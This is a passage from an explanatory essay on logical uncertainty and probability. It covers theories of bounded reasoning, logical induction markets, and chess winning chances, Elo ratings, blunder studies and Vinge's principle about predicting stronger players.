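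Critics find this too lenient. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that Hacking's theory counts people as rational as long as they don't notice their own inconsistencies, however obvious. Hacking had seen the problem. He wrote that in the standard theory "the Dutch Book argument is used to club a man into reasoning", and he thought there might be a better way to make people reason. Dogramaci raises a related worry, that requiring people to be certain of a statement once they have ruled out its being false might never forbid anything, because any statement might still seem possibly false to somebody.

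Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There is no single statement that everybody must be certain of, but each person has ruled out some worlds and so must be certain of some statements. In his logic classes, he has proved many times that "if *p* then *q*" implies "if not *q* then not *p*". If some lapse left him only 50% confident of it, he would be irrational by his own standard. This answers Dogramaci but not Eells, because a person who had never reasoned at all still could not be called irrational by that standard.

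Pettigrew's own answer to that complaint uses a theorem Good published in 1967, by which getting free information before choosing never lowers the expected value of a person's decisions. Someone for whom reasoning is free should therefore draw every conclusion that might affect what she does. Pettigrew uses this to explain why ideal agents without limits on computing or storage must still be omniscient. Information costs Savage's bettor £5 and is worth at most 90p, so the bettor does nothing wrong by guessing.

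### Learning that a theory explains an old fact

Scientists also learn logical facts, and the standard theory has trouble explaining why this matters. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for the difference, and physicists regarded this as strong evidence for it. But they were already certain of the shift. Learning something that already has a probability of 1 can't change any other probability, so in the standard theory the shift couldn't support Einstein's theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out this problem of "old evidence" in 1980. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey more aptly calls it the problem of a new explanation of common knowledge.

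Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that Einstein learned a logical relation between his theory, H, and the shift in the orbit, E. Garber added "H entails E" to the scientist's language as a separate statement, which can have a probability between 0 and 1. Since E is certain, four possibilities remain. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| | H entails E | H doesn't entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
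| H is false | 0.20 | 0.60 |

At first H has a probability of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. When the scientist proves that H entails E, only the left-hand column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. With other starting values the probability might stay the same or fall, so Garber showed only that a logical discovery can support a theory.

This model has to include "H entails E" as a separate statement. Pettigrew explains that we can't represent the discovery that H entails E by ruling out the world in which H is true and E is false. Einstein was certain of E, so he had already given that world a probability of 0, and ruling it out wouldn't change any of his other probabilities.

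But Garber's approach doesn't cover every case either. Someone who doesn't yet understand what "H entails E" means needs to rule out the world in which H is true, E is false and H entails E. None of the three statements she has opinions about is false only in that world. We could add a statement that is, but she would then have to learn what it meant, which raises the same problem. Pettigrew concludes that people sometimes rule out worlds directly, without learning that any statement they had considered is true. The martingale condition doesn't apply in such cases, because they never had a probability for what they were about to learn.

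Garber's scientist also remains omniscient within her own small language. Garber required her to be certain of every truth of propositional logic that she can express in it, including some too complicated for anyone to recognise. Propositional logic can express a mate in two, so a chess player who met this requirement, with a language that covered all the moves and replies, would never miss one.

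In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman limited both the statements an agent considers and the deductions she can make. Her probabilities need to respect only the logical relations she can establish with those deductions. If she considers more statements or carries out more deductions, the requirements become stricter and her probabilities may have to change. Gaifman therefore held that such probabilities depend on context, so the same person may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same statement when working on different problems.

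### Conclusions within reach

Hacking's and Pettigrew's theories describe what a person has already ruled out, but little of what she can work out. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, think a good theory must include both. They reject the idea that a reasoner's probabilities should always respect easy implications, because a chain of easy steps leads to every logical consequence, as in Dogramaci's argument. Instead, they describe how her probabilities can change when she reasons.

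Their agent can apply a set of inference rules up to *n* times. One statement *n*-entails another if the agent can get from the first to the second within *n* applications. She spreads her probability over a set of worlds, some of them impossible. An impossible world can contain any inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences. Her probability for a statement is the total probability of the worlds that contain it. When she reasons for *n* steps, each impossible world may gain sentences that follow from its contents within *n* steps, but its probability stays the same.

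Suppose a player in the counter game gives weight 0.7 to a world that contains "this pile is a multiple of four" and "if this pile is a multiple of four, I am lost", but not "I am lost". She gives the remaining 0.3 to a world that contains only the second sentence. Neither world contains "I am lost", so her probability for it is 0. After one step of reasoning, it can be 0.7.

Skipper and Bjerring prove that this holds in general.

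- If A *n*-entails B and she gives A probability *x*, then some *n*-step process of reasoning will bring B to at least *x*.
- If she can prove a statement from nothing in *n* steps, some *n*-step process will make her certain of it.

Two inferences in a row may take more than *n* steps, so the model can describe someone who makes every short inference and still misses a long one.

The limit of *n* steps applies to each conclusion separately, so an "*n*-step process" can produce any number of conclusions as long as each is within *n* steps of the start. This overestimates a chess player who has time to work out the consequences of any one of her thirty possible moves, but not of all thirty.

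The framework also doesn't require her to reason, because one of the processes open to her is to do nothing. Whatever is true after every possible process is therefore already true now. The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that a theory of rationality should tell people what they ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should do this. They repeat Harman's warning about mental clutter, and compare someone who draws every conclusion within reach to someone who collects every piece of evidence she can get.

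None of these theories explains why 0.1 is a better probability for the digit than 0.9. The axioms of Good, Hacking, Pettigrew, and Skipper and Bjerring permit both as long as a person hasn't computed the digit. The better choice is 0.1 because 7 makes up about a tenth of the digits of π computed so far, and nobody has found a pattern that would allow a better guess. To use this evidence, a theory needs a rule for learning about uncomputed facts from computed ones.

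### A market in theorems

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic. They judge the algorithm using an imaginary market that opens once a day, forever.

1. A theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a public list. It is slow, but eventually it proves everything that can be proved.
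2. The market sets prices, between nothing and £1, for tickets that pay £1 if a given statement is true. The prices are its probabilities.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a computer program that has to decide on its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.
4. To value a trader's tickets, we consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the statements that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the list so far.

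A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them. This is much weaker than requiring that no Dutch book exist, because a trader can't take advantage of an error that it can't find in time.

Such prices can exist only if a trader's orders change gradually as the prices change. A trader that bought whenever a price was below 50p and sold whenever it was 50p or more could gain at any price, because it would profit from buying if the claim were true and from selling if it were false. When orders change gradually, a theorem about continuous functions guarantees that on any day there are prices at which a given trader can't gain from that day's trade, whatever the truth turns out to be. The algorithm combines a growing list of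 traders into one, limits how much each can lose, and searches for such prices.

Suppose that on day *n* the market sells tickets that pay £1 if the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is 7. The positions soon become too remote for any trader to compute the digits in time. If the price stayed at 15p, a trader could keep selling tickets indefinitely, with only a few unsettled at once, and pay out on about a tenth of them, making an average profit of about 5p a ticket. If the price stayed at 5p, a trader could profit by buying. The price must therefore approach 10p, provided that 7 makes up a tenth of these digits and that no fast program can predict where it occurs. Both conditions are widely believed to hold for π, but neither has been proved.

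The prices also come to reflect exact patterns. In the counter game, a pile of 4 × 2ⁿ counters is always lost for the player to move. A trader that buys the ticket for this statement every day can't lose in the end, so the price has to approach £1, even if the theorem prover is still labelling much smaller piles one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can write the statements down in polynomial time, the algorithm learns such patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could evaluate the statements.

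The price of each statement converges to a fixed value, and together these values obey the standard axioms of probability. The prices of provable statements converge to 1 and those of refutable ones to 0, so the market approaches logical omniscience over infinite time.

These guarantees all concern the long run. If we replaced the market's prices for the first million days with random numbers, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader could make more than a finite profit from those days. The criterion therefore does not constrain the price on any particular day. This is a serious limitation for a chess player with two hours on her clock. The value of chess is a single statement, which the theorem prover will eventually settle. Its price must then go to £1 or to nothing, but until then the criterion allows any price. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

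MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, similarly combines probability with the theory of algorithms to define fair bets on unproved statements, and discusses traders with limited computing resources. He connects this to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's prediction of a future paper reporting that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true with a probability above 0.99999, and that certainty would cost ten billion dollars. MacFie argues that such a probability would unavoidably depend in part on personal judgement. The logical induction criterion supports this view, since it allows two markets to disagree about a conjecture as long as it remains unsettled.

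### Decisions instead of prices

A market sets prices for everything, but people mostly need to choose between a few options, and they see only how their choice turned out. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, addresses this situation. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, including bets on distant digits of π, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward.

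Simple programs called hypotheses compete to advise the agent. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts how much reward that option will bring. The agent counts as rational in this framework if it meets two conditions in the long run.

- Its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent tests it again and again, and rejects it only if it breaks its promises.

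Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between 15p in cash and a ticket that pays £1 if a new remote digit is 7. According to one hypothesis, the agent should take the ticket and can expect 50p. The agent tries it, gets £1 about once in ten times, and stops believing that estimate. According to another, it should take the cash and can expect 15p, which it always receives. The agent therefore comes to choose the cash almost every time. Oesterheld and his colleagues prove more generally that such agents learn to value lotteries at their expected reward, whether the results are truly random or only unpredictable to an efficient program.

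This comes closer than logical induction to what Savage wanted, because it judges the agent by its decisions and never requires it to compute the digit. It also needs no probabilities for statements that don't affect a choice. But an agent can again make any finite number of bad decisions and still count as rational, and learning eventually is little help to someone who faces a single important choice.

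### Whether a false digit implies a fortune

Some people object that assigning probabilities to false mathematical statements leads to absurd bets. Suppose you are 50% confident that a remote digit of π is odd and 50% confident that it is even. One of these statements is false and contradicts the definition of π. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the false statement implies that you will win a billion pounds. Since you gave that statement a probability of 50%, you should apparently be willing to pay up to half a billion pounds for a chance to win the billion.

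A quick reply is that you can't derive "you will win a billion" from either "the digit is odd" or "the digit is even", because you don't know which is false. You can prove that if the digit is odd, then if it is also even you will win a billion, but this is harmless. To prove that you will win from the false statement alone, you would have to compute the digit, and then that statement would have a probability of 0.

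The quick reply isn't quite enough, because the objection works even if you don't know which statement is false. In the standard theory, a statement's consequences are at least as probable as the statement. Either "odd" or "even" implies the billion, and you gave each of them a probability of 0.5, so the billion must also have a probability of at least 0.5.

This argument is valid, and it shows that nobody can keep the whole standard theory while being unsure of the digit. Good's axiom avoids the conclusion because it applies only to implications that you have seen. You have seen that one of the two implications holds, but not which one. In Hacking's terms, a world in which the digit is odd and you win nothing remains possible for you, and so does one in which it is even and you win nothing. A strange consequence is that anyone who is 50% confident of each parity can be sure that her probabilities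 violate the standard axioms, though she can't tell where.

Conditional probabilities cause more trouble. Suppose we ask how confident you would be of Goldbach's conjecture if the digit were odd. If the digit is really even, we are asking about an arithmetic that can't exist, and it is unclear how much of ordinary arithmetic we should keep. Skipper and Bjerring can define the answer as the weight of the worlds that contain both statements divided by the weight of those that contain "the digit is odd". But their impossible worlds can contain almost any set of sentences, so the definition allows any answer. For a remote digit, it seems reasonable to leave the conjecture's probability unchanged. If we instead supposed that a statement many proofs rely on were false, we would need to decide which of those proofs still count, and there is no generally accepted way to do this.

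### Digits and coins

Others think uncertainty about logic needs no special theory because it is the same as any other uncertainty. Suppose someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a box. The result is already fixed, just as the digit is. On this view, 50% describes a person who lacks the right instrument, which is an X-ray machine for the coin and a computer for the digit.

The way computers find large prime numbers for codes, including those that protect bank details, is good evidence for this view. A standard test checks a candidate using a randomly chosen number. A prime always passes, while a composite number passes at most a quarter of the time. Among odd numbers of about a thousand digits, roughly one in 1,150 is prime. A composite has less than one chance in a million of passing ten independent tests, so if a randomly chosen odd number of this size passes all ten, the odds are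 at least 900 to 1 that it is prime. This is an ordinary application of Bayes' theorem to a question that arithmetic has already settled.

The similarity holds when the person can list the possible results in advance, as she can with a digit, a coin or a primality test, but it is weaker when she can't. A scientist can usually make an observation, wait for the result, and then think about what it means. With a logical question, thinking itself produces new results, so the person may change her probabilities while she is still deciding how to set them.

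Someone who knew every logical consequence of the bettors' information would be certain of the digit of π but still only 50% confident about the covered coin. Two people with the same information about the coin can therefore bet on equal terms even if one is much cleverer, but someone betting on a digit of π has to consider how much the other bettor has calculated.

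## Winning chances in a determined game

Chess commentators often say that White has a 75% chance, although the game value of the position is already a win, a draw or a loss. The percentage estimates how well White would actually do, on average, if players like these two played on from similar positions.

An estimate of winning chances makes sense even for two fixed programs, whose actual result is also determined. Someone who hasn't run the programs can still estimate how often programs of this strength win from similar positions. This estimate is a dynamic probability in Good's sense, since running the programs would replace it with certainty.

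### One position, several numbers

The counter game is small enough to work out these chances exactly. Suppose a novice takes one, two or three counters at random. An expert knows the rule of four, and when every move loses, she leaves the pile from which a novice is most likely to make a mistake.

| Who is playing | Chance that the player to move wins with 4 counters | With 5 counters |
|---|---|---|
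| Two experts | 0% | 100% |
| Two novices | 33% | 56% |
| Expert to move against a novice | 67% | 100% |
| Novice to move against an expert | 0% | 11% |

We can work out the chances for two novices by starting from the smallest piles. A novice with two counters left wins half the time by taking both, and otherwise leaves the last one for his opponent. With three left his chance is also 1/2, and with four it is 1/3. A novice with five counters leaves four, three or two, from which his opponent wins with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, so his own chance is (2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 5/9, or 56%. To beat an expert from five, the novice must first take exactly one counter. The expert then leaves three, and the novice must take them all. He has a one in three chance of making the right move each time, so his chance of winning is 1/9.

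All eight percentages are correct, and none conflicts with the pile's value, which is a loss at four and a win at five. Only the two experts' chances match that value. When an expert plays a novice, the difference in skill can matter more than the value. For example, the expert wins two games in three from a lost pile.

Chess games can end in draws, so statisticians usually give an expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2. An expected score of 75% could mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or two wins and two draws. Commentators who call both of these "a 75% chance" obscure the difference between them.

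### Good's conjecture about material

Good proposed a simple rule for how extra pieces change a player's chances. Leave out the draws and divide the number of wins by the number of losses to get the odds of winning. Good conjectured that a material advantage adds to the logarithm of these odds:

log(odds) = log(odds with equal material) + *k* × *m*

Here *m* is the advantage in pawns, and *k* is a constant that is larger for stronger players. Each extra pawn adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, so it multiplies the odds by the same factor.

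Suppose an extra pawn triples a player's odds of winning a decisive game, and a bishop is worth 3.25 pawns. An extra bishop then multiplies the odds by 3^3.25, or about 35.5. If the odds were even before, the player with the extra bishop wins about 97% of decisive games. If half of all games are draws, she wins about 49% of the total and her expected score is 74%. Weaker players benefit less from an extra bishop. If a pawn multiplies their odds by only 1.5, a bishop multiplies them by about 3.7, which gives 79% of decisive games.

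The rule can't hold for perfect players. Between them, an extra pawn either always wins or never wins, depending on the position's value, so it doesn't multiply the odds by any factor. Good's constant measures how reliably players who make mistakes turn an advantage into a win.

### What human games show

The closest test of the conjecture uses chess engines, which are programs that evaluate a position in units called pawns. An evaluation of +1.30 means an advantage that the engine considers worth 1.3 pawns. In *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compares evaluations with results, using over 100,000 moves from games in which both players had ratings within ten points of 2000 (a strong amateur level). The average scores lie almost exactly on this curve:

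expected score = A + (1 − 2A)/(1 + *e*^(−B*v*))

In this formula, *v* is the evaluation, B is the steepness of the curve, and A is a small allowance for blunders. If A were zero, the logarithm of score/(1 − score) would be B × *v*. That is Good's rule with expected scores in place of decisive games and evaluations in place of material. Regan (2024) reports in *Time and Difficulty* that for two players rated 2000, an advantage of 1.30 gives an expected score of about 75%.

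The curve is steeper for stronger players, as Good expected, and the difference between levels is more pronounced when drawn games are excluded. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), an earlier post about his work with Tamal Biswas, Regan wrote that the curve flattens "only a little" for weaker players. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size.

The conjecture fails for very large advantages. In his University at Buffalo lecture notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), Regan puts A at about 0.025, so a player at this level expects to score about 2.5% even from a hopeless position. If a pawn tripled the odds and a queen were worth nine pawns, a player a queen down would win one decisive game in about 20,000, but amateurs blunder too often for that. Regan also warns that the close fit is partly a statistical illusion, because many of the positions come from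 the same games and so share a result.

Engine evaluations also include many factors besides material, such as king safety. *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*, a page on a chess programming wiki, compares game results with material count alone, but it assumes a curve of this shape.

Human players' winning chances also depend on whose turn it is. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) examined about 700,000 tournament moves. At the same evaluation, which already accounts for the advantage of having the move, human players scored 2–3% less when it was their own turn than when it was their opponent's. The researchers attribute this to the player to move having the first opportunity to blunder. The effect almost disappears in games between computers, which rarely blunder.

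### An engine's published conversion

Some chess engines now define their evaluation units by game results. For Stockfish, a leading free engine, an evaluation of +1.00 means that it wins half its games from that position against an equally strong opponent. Its developers explain that the chances also depend on the time limit, and that against a weak opponent it can win even from a position with a negative evaluation.

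The developers refitted the conversion on 1 September 2026, using about two million games that the engine had played against versions of itself. According to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the change affects only the numbers that the engine displays. An advantage that it would have shown as 0.78 before the update now appears as roughly 1.00, but the engine chooses the same moves. The published figures fit this formula, at the standard amount of material used for the conversion:

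chance of winning = 1/(1 + *e*^((1 − *v*)/0.199))

The chance of losing is the same formula with −*v* in place of *v*, and the remaining games are draws.

| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 1 |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.05% | About 140 |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.004% | About 11,400 |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.00003% | About 3.4 million |

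By Good's rule, each unit should multiply the odds by the same factor, but here the first multiplies them by about 11,400 and the second by only about 300. The odds still rise far faster than they do for human players, which agrees with the other half of his conjecture. However, these units are no longer pawns in the ordinary sense, and the estimates of the tiny chances of losing depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

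More basically, strong engines almost never lose from a better position. An advantage mainly turns their draws into wins, but Good's odds exclude draws. His rule is a reasonable approximation for people with moderate advantages, but much less useful for engines.

The percentage that corresponds to an evaluation therefore depends on who is playing. Regan raises this problem in lecture notes, asking "whose win expectation will you use?" At +1.00, Stockfish's expected score against an equal opponent is 75%, with wins in half the games and draws in the other half. A formula that Lichess uses for its players, quoted in the forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, gives about 59% for the same evaluation. Part of the difference may come from changes in Stockfish's units, but much of it comes from the players.

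### Ratings and expected scores

We can also predict results from the players alone, without looking at the board. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives every player a rating based on past results. A bright beginner has about 1000 points, a master 2200 and a world champion about 2800. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, her expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

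With a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player should score 1/1.56, or 64%. With a gap of 400 points, she should score 1/1.1, or 91%. Over a hundred games, a 64% score could come from 64 wins and 36 losses, or from 28 wins and 72 draws.

The formula is another curve of the kind that Good proposed. Every 400 points of rating difference multiply score/(1 − score) by ten, so we can compare a difference in rating with a difference in material. A 150-point advantage gives a 70% score, about the same as an extra pawn gives when both players are rated near 2000. The 150-point advantage gives 70% at any level, but an extra pawn is worth more to stronger players. Regan remarks that it matters little to a beginner, whereas an opponent who is a pawn behind against the world champion has little hope.

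Elo's formula works well on average but can go wrong for particular groups. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan describes how the ratings of players below 2000 became unreliable in the 2010s. A player rated 1398 should score less than 20% against one rated 1658, but such underdogs were doing better than predicted. Single matches are also hard to predict. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) reports that before the 2016 world championship, Magnus Carlsen's 81-point lead over Sergey Karjakin gave him an expected score of 61% in each game. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight used this to give Carlsen an 88% chance of winning the match. The regular games ended 6–6, but one match is too few to test the forecast.

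### Errors in endgames with known values

Ratings summarize whole games, so they don't show how much of a player's result comes from skill and how much from the positions the player faces. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied this question in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, using positions with at most six pieces, where endgame tables give the value of every move. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out lost positions because no move can make those worse.

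The data came from about 200 million games between amateurs on an internet server and about a million games from international tournaments. Of the online games, the analysis included only those in which each player had three minutes. The resulting sample had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

Anderson and colleagues measured the danger of a position by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call its blunder potential. If 6 of 12 moves are blunders, a player who moves at random will blunder half the time. Real players blunder much less often, and their error rates roughly match a model in which each safe move is *c* times as likely as each blunder, where *c* is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If half the moves are blunders, the model gives an error rate of about 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players.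 If nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%.

Over a wide range, a position's blunder potential affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased errors more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a potential of 0.9 than online players rated 1200 did in positions with a potential of 0.3.

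Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered, so that they could compare skill, time and difficulty directly. They used equal numbers of blunders and safe moves, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
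| All three | 75% |

With the exact position held fixed, the player's rating alone gave 62% and the players' remaining times gave 54%. Skill does help, but differences between positions hide most of its effect.

These figures are consistent with a player rated 1800 nearly always beating one rated 1200, because a game consists of many moves and small differences add up. Suppose one player blunders on 1% of moves and another on 3%. Both will probably avoid a blunder on any single move, but over 40 moves the first has a 67% chance of making none and the second only 30%.

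The study still gives difficulty an advantage, because the program got the number of blunders from the endgame tables, and no player can see that number by looking at the board. The results also come from small endgames, and the amateurs were playing very fast, so the balance might be different in a slow game with all the pieces.

In a few positions, some of them common, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones, contrary to the general pattern. Anderson and colleagues couldn't explain these blunders as deliberate risks, because the players already had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

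### Predicting which move a person will play

For most chess positions we have no table of values, so Regan uses engine evaluations instead. His model takes a player's rating and estimates the probability of every legal move. If a move is δ pawns worse than the best one, its probability is the best move's probability raised to the power

exp((δ/*s*)^*c*)

The constants *s* and *c* describe the player, and this *c* is unrelated to the one in the endgame study. A player with a smaller *s* notices smaller differences between moves, and one with a larger *c* makes big mistakes less often. Regan set these constants using games from 2010 to 2019 between closely matched players at levels from 1025 to 2825. The current model has a third constant, *h*, which allows for moves that at first look better or worse than they turn out to be.

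Suppose there are three moves, worth 0, 0.1 and 0.2 pawns less than the best. With *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.144, the powers are 1, 2 and 4. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, they are about 57%, 32% and 11%. For a stronger player with *s* = 0.091, the powers are 1, 3 and 9, and the probabilities are about 67%, 30% and 3%. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of 0.054 pawns for the weaker player and 0.036 for the stronger one. Regan calls this expected loss the hazard of the position, and it depends on the player to move.

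In the basic model, the best move is always the most likely one, even for a beginner. Beginners often miss it, but they spread their other choices over many worse moves, so each of those is less common. In *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019), Regan tested this on positions with at least ten moves within a quarter of a pawn of the best. Players rated 1000 to 1200 chose the engine's top-ranked move 17.8% of the time and its second-ranked move 13.2%.

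He improved the predictions by looking at how an engine's evaluation of each move changes as it searches deeper. Players tend to choose moves that look good at first, even if a deeper search reveals a flaw. The improved 2019 model predicted the novices' moves in 20.0% of these positions. For elite players, rated 2600 to 2800, it predicted 34.6%, compared with 30.9% for always guessing the engine's first choice. These positions were deliberately difficult to predict, unlike the many positions that have only one sensible move.

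### When to stop calculating

A player choosing between such moves also has to decide how long to think. Another minute may reveal a better move, but saving that minute might prevent a blunder later. The value of more analysis is the expected score of the move she would choose after thinking longer, minus that of the move she would choose now.

Suppose a player has thoroughly analysed move A and gives it an expected score of 0.60. She estimates move B at 0.55, but has seen a promising attack that begins with it. She thinks that another minute's analysis has a 25% chance of raising her estimate of B to 0.85, and will otherwise lower it to 0.45. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.55, as they should if her present estimate is sensible. If she takes the minute, she will play B when the attack works and A when it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.6625.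 This is 0.0625 more than she would expect from playing A immediately, so she should take the minute if having one less later would lower her expected score by less than that.

Good introduced the term *agitation* for the expected size of the change in a position's estimated value after one more unit of analysis. The direction of the change is ignored because expected rises and falls cancel out. The agitation of the position after B is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15. Positions with many captures and threats tend to have high agitation, while in a quiet position another minute of analysis usually changes the estimate little.

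Analyzing a move is useful only if it might change the player's choice, even when the move's agitation is high. Suppose a third move, C, has an estimate of 0.30, and another minute of analysis is equally likely to change it to 0.10 or 0.50. C's agitation is 0.20, higher than B's, but she would play A whatever she found.

Looking one step ahead can also make her stop too early. *Depth of Satisficing* describes how Vladimir Kramnik fell into such a trap against Viswanathan Anand in their 2008 world championship match. He captured a pawn, which seemed to leave him a pawn ahead. Stockfish also rated the capture favorably when it searched between 9 and 14 half-moves deep, and it did not find Anand's winning knight move until depth 15. Searching one step deeper within that range would have given Kramnik no reason to keep looking. If each extra step of analysis leaves the estimate unchanged, the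 agitation is low and stopping seems reasonable, even when several more steps would reverse the decision.

Regan and Biswas found signs of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that seems good enough, in over a million moves from tournament games. For moves that turned out to be mistakes, they measured how deeply an engine had to search before it rated the better move higher. This depth rose steadily with rating, from close to zero for novices to just over ten for the best players. It was also lower for moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time, than for moves 9 to 25.

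Deciding whether to think also takes thought, so a player has to rely on experience to judge which positions deserve another minute. Using up time also matters more when little of it is left. In the three-minute games that Anderson and colleagues studied, error rates hardly depended on the time remaining until about ten seconds were left, and then they rose sharply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position. People probably think longest when they don't know what to do, so this doesn't show that thinking does harm.

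### Why a player with more time may complicate the game

A player's time pressure also gives the opponent a reason to choose difficult positions. If White has ten minutes left and Black has thirty seconds, White may prefer a complicated move to a simple one of the same value, or even to one that an engine rates slightly higher. Both players are more likely to make mistakes after the complicated move, but White has time to look for them.

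The endgame study gives some evidence for and against this plan. Errors become much more common when players have only seconds left, but extra time reduces them by a smaller proportion in dangerous positions than in safe ones. White can also blunder in the complications. Suppose that White would blunder 2% of the time and Black 4% in the simple position, but 10% and 16% in the complicated one. Black would blunder 1.6 times as often as White instead of twice as often, but the gap between their rates would grow from 2 percentage points to 6. Complicating may then be worthwhile, provided that White's mistakes aren't more damaging than Black's.

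Anderson and colleagues call a related idea speculative play. Two moves may both lead to drawn positions, but one position may be much harder for the opponent to hold. Their definition of a blunder treats the two moves as equal, although the move that leads to the harder position wins more often in practice. They left open whether stronger players steer opponents towards dangerous positions.

Regan has tried to measure the difficulty a player creates as the opponent's expected loss in each position, which again depends on the opponent's rating. If he assumes an opponent as strong as the player, Carlsen seems to create only a third as much difficulty as a player rated 2000 does with the same positions, because an opponent of Carlsen's strength would handle them better. If he assumes an opponent rated 2000 for everyone, he can compare players fairly, but Carlsen has little reason to set traps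 for someone he would beat anyway.

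## Expecting a stronger player to win without foreseeing the moves

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and a spectator can forecast this without knowing any of the moves the favourite will play, even though the moves alone decide the game. A spectator who could foresee all the favourite's moves would be just as strong a player.

### Why some moves must come as a surprise

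In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ (lecture slides, *Chess and Informatics*). If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So if you can't play that well, you must mispredict its move in some positions.

The Arbital entry *Vinge's Principle* names this conclusion after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The conclusion applies only to games too complicated for perfect play. In the counter game, anyone who knows the rule of four can play as well as any expert and can predict every move that an expert makes from a won pile.

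Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

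Weaker players can predict a stronger player's moves much better than chance in chess, because many moves are forced or obvious. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager used statistics to suggest that Topalov's opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, was getting help from a computer. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of lecture slides, describes an attempt to reproduce the figures. In the second game, 29 of Kramnik's last 32 moves did match the choices of a leading program. But 21 of the 32 were completely forced, and in five more positions several moves tied for best. Of the remaining six moves, four matched and two were clear mistakes, which the slides describe as indistinguishable from random. A modest club player might have predicted the 21 forced moves as well as the program did.

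Moves are much harder to predict when a player has several good options. In positions with at least ten good moves, Regan's improved model predicted only about a third of elite players' moves. A weaker player might therefore correctly guess 36 of a champion's 40 moves and still lose because of the other four.

Predictions made with a machine's help are consistent with the principle. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves exactly, but playing those moves would show only that the person and the machine together are as strong as the machine. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry raises a harder case, in which a person carries out Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. If the program examines 100 million positions before choosing a move, and the person needs a minute for each, one prediction takes about 190 years. With unlimited time, the person would play as well as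 Deep Blue, but the principle applies to players who have to move within a time limit, as in any real game.

A player can also be unpredictable for reasons other than strength. The next move of a beginner who plays at random is just as hard to guess as a stronger player's, but you expect to beat the beginner. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe may choose different corners for no particular reason.

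### From a rejected story to Vingean uncertainty

Vinge came across the problem as a writer. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he says he never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to work out everything the character would think of.

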